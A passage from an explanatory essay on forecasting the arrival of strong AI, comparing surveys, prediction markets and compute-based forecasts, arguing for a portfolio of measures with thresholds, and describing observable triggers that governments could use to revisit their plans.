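Expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasts from computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a stronger signal. These methods are not fully independent, since the experts and the traders see the same new AI models and can read the same forecasts. The methods also agree more on the direction than on the date. The markets and the computing forecasts point to the 2030s, while the survey's median is 2047.

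Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons. Leaked test questions raise benchmark scores but don't help an agent with new work inside a company. Staff who overestimate their own speed raise reported uplift but not scores on a secret test. If measures like these gave the same date, a single mistake probably wouldn't explain it. Disagreement can show which premise is weak. Naam's comparison, for example, casts doubt on the link between METR's tasks and real work, whatever the growth rate.

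### A set instead of a single measure

Costa's audit reviewed 16 directions for measuring AI, from training resources to field experiments, and found none that could replace all the others. It recommends a portfolio of measures, each with a stated purpose. OpenAI's November report on its own research roughly follows this approach. It covers inputs (such as the use of agents), the research process, and outputs (such as experiments and scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index).

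A set of measures can be better than a single one at showing that strong AI has arrived. If a system must pass a threshold on every measure, a high score on one can't make up for a missing ability, and shortcuts that work on one test may fail on another.

Using several measures makes the arrival harder to date, because the date depends on when the last measure crosses its threshold. If three measures each have a 50% chance of crossing by 2030, the chance that all three will is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they always cross together. The forecaster therefore needs a trend and a threshold for each measure, and an estimate of how closely the measures are related. The slowest measure may well be one with little past data, such as judgment on work that nobody can score automatically. Averaging the measures into one index gives a single trend, but a high average can hide a missing ability.

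For some purposes a date isn't necessary. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose observable triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither would mean that strong AI had arrived, but a planner who had assumed it was decades away would have good reason to revise that assumption.
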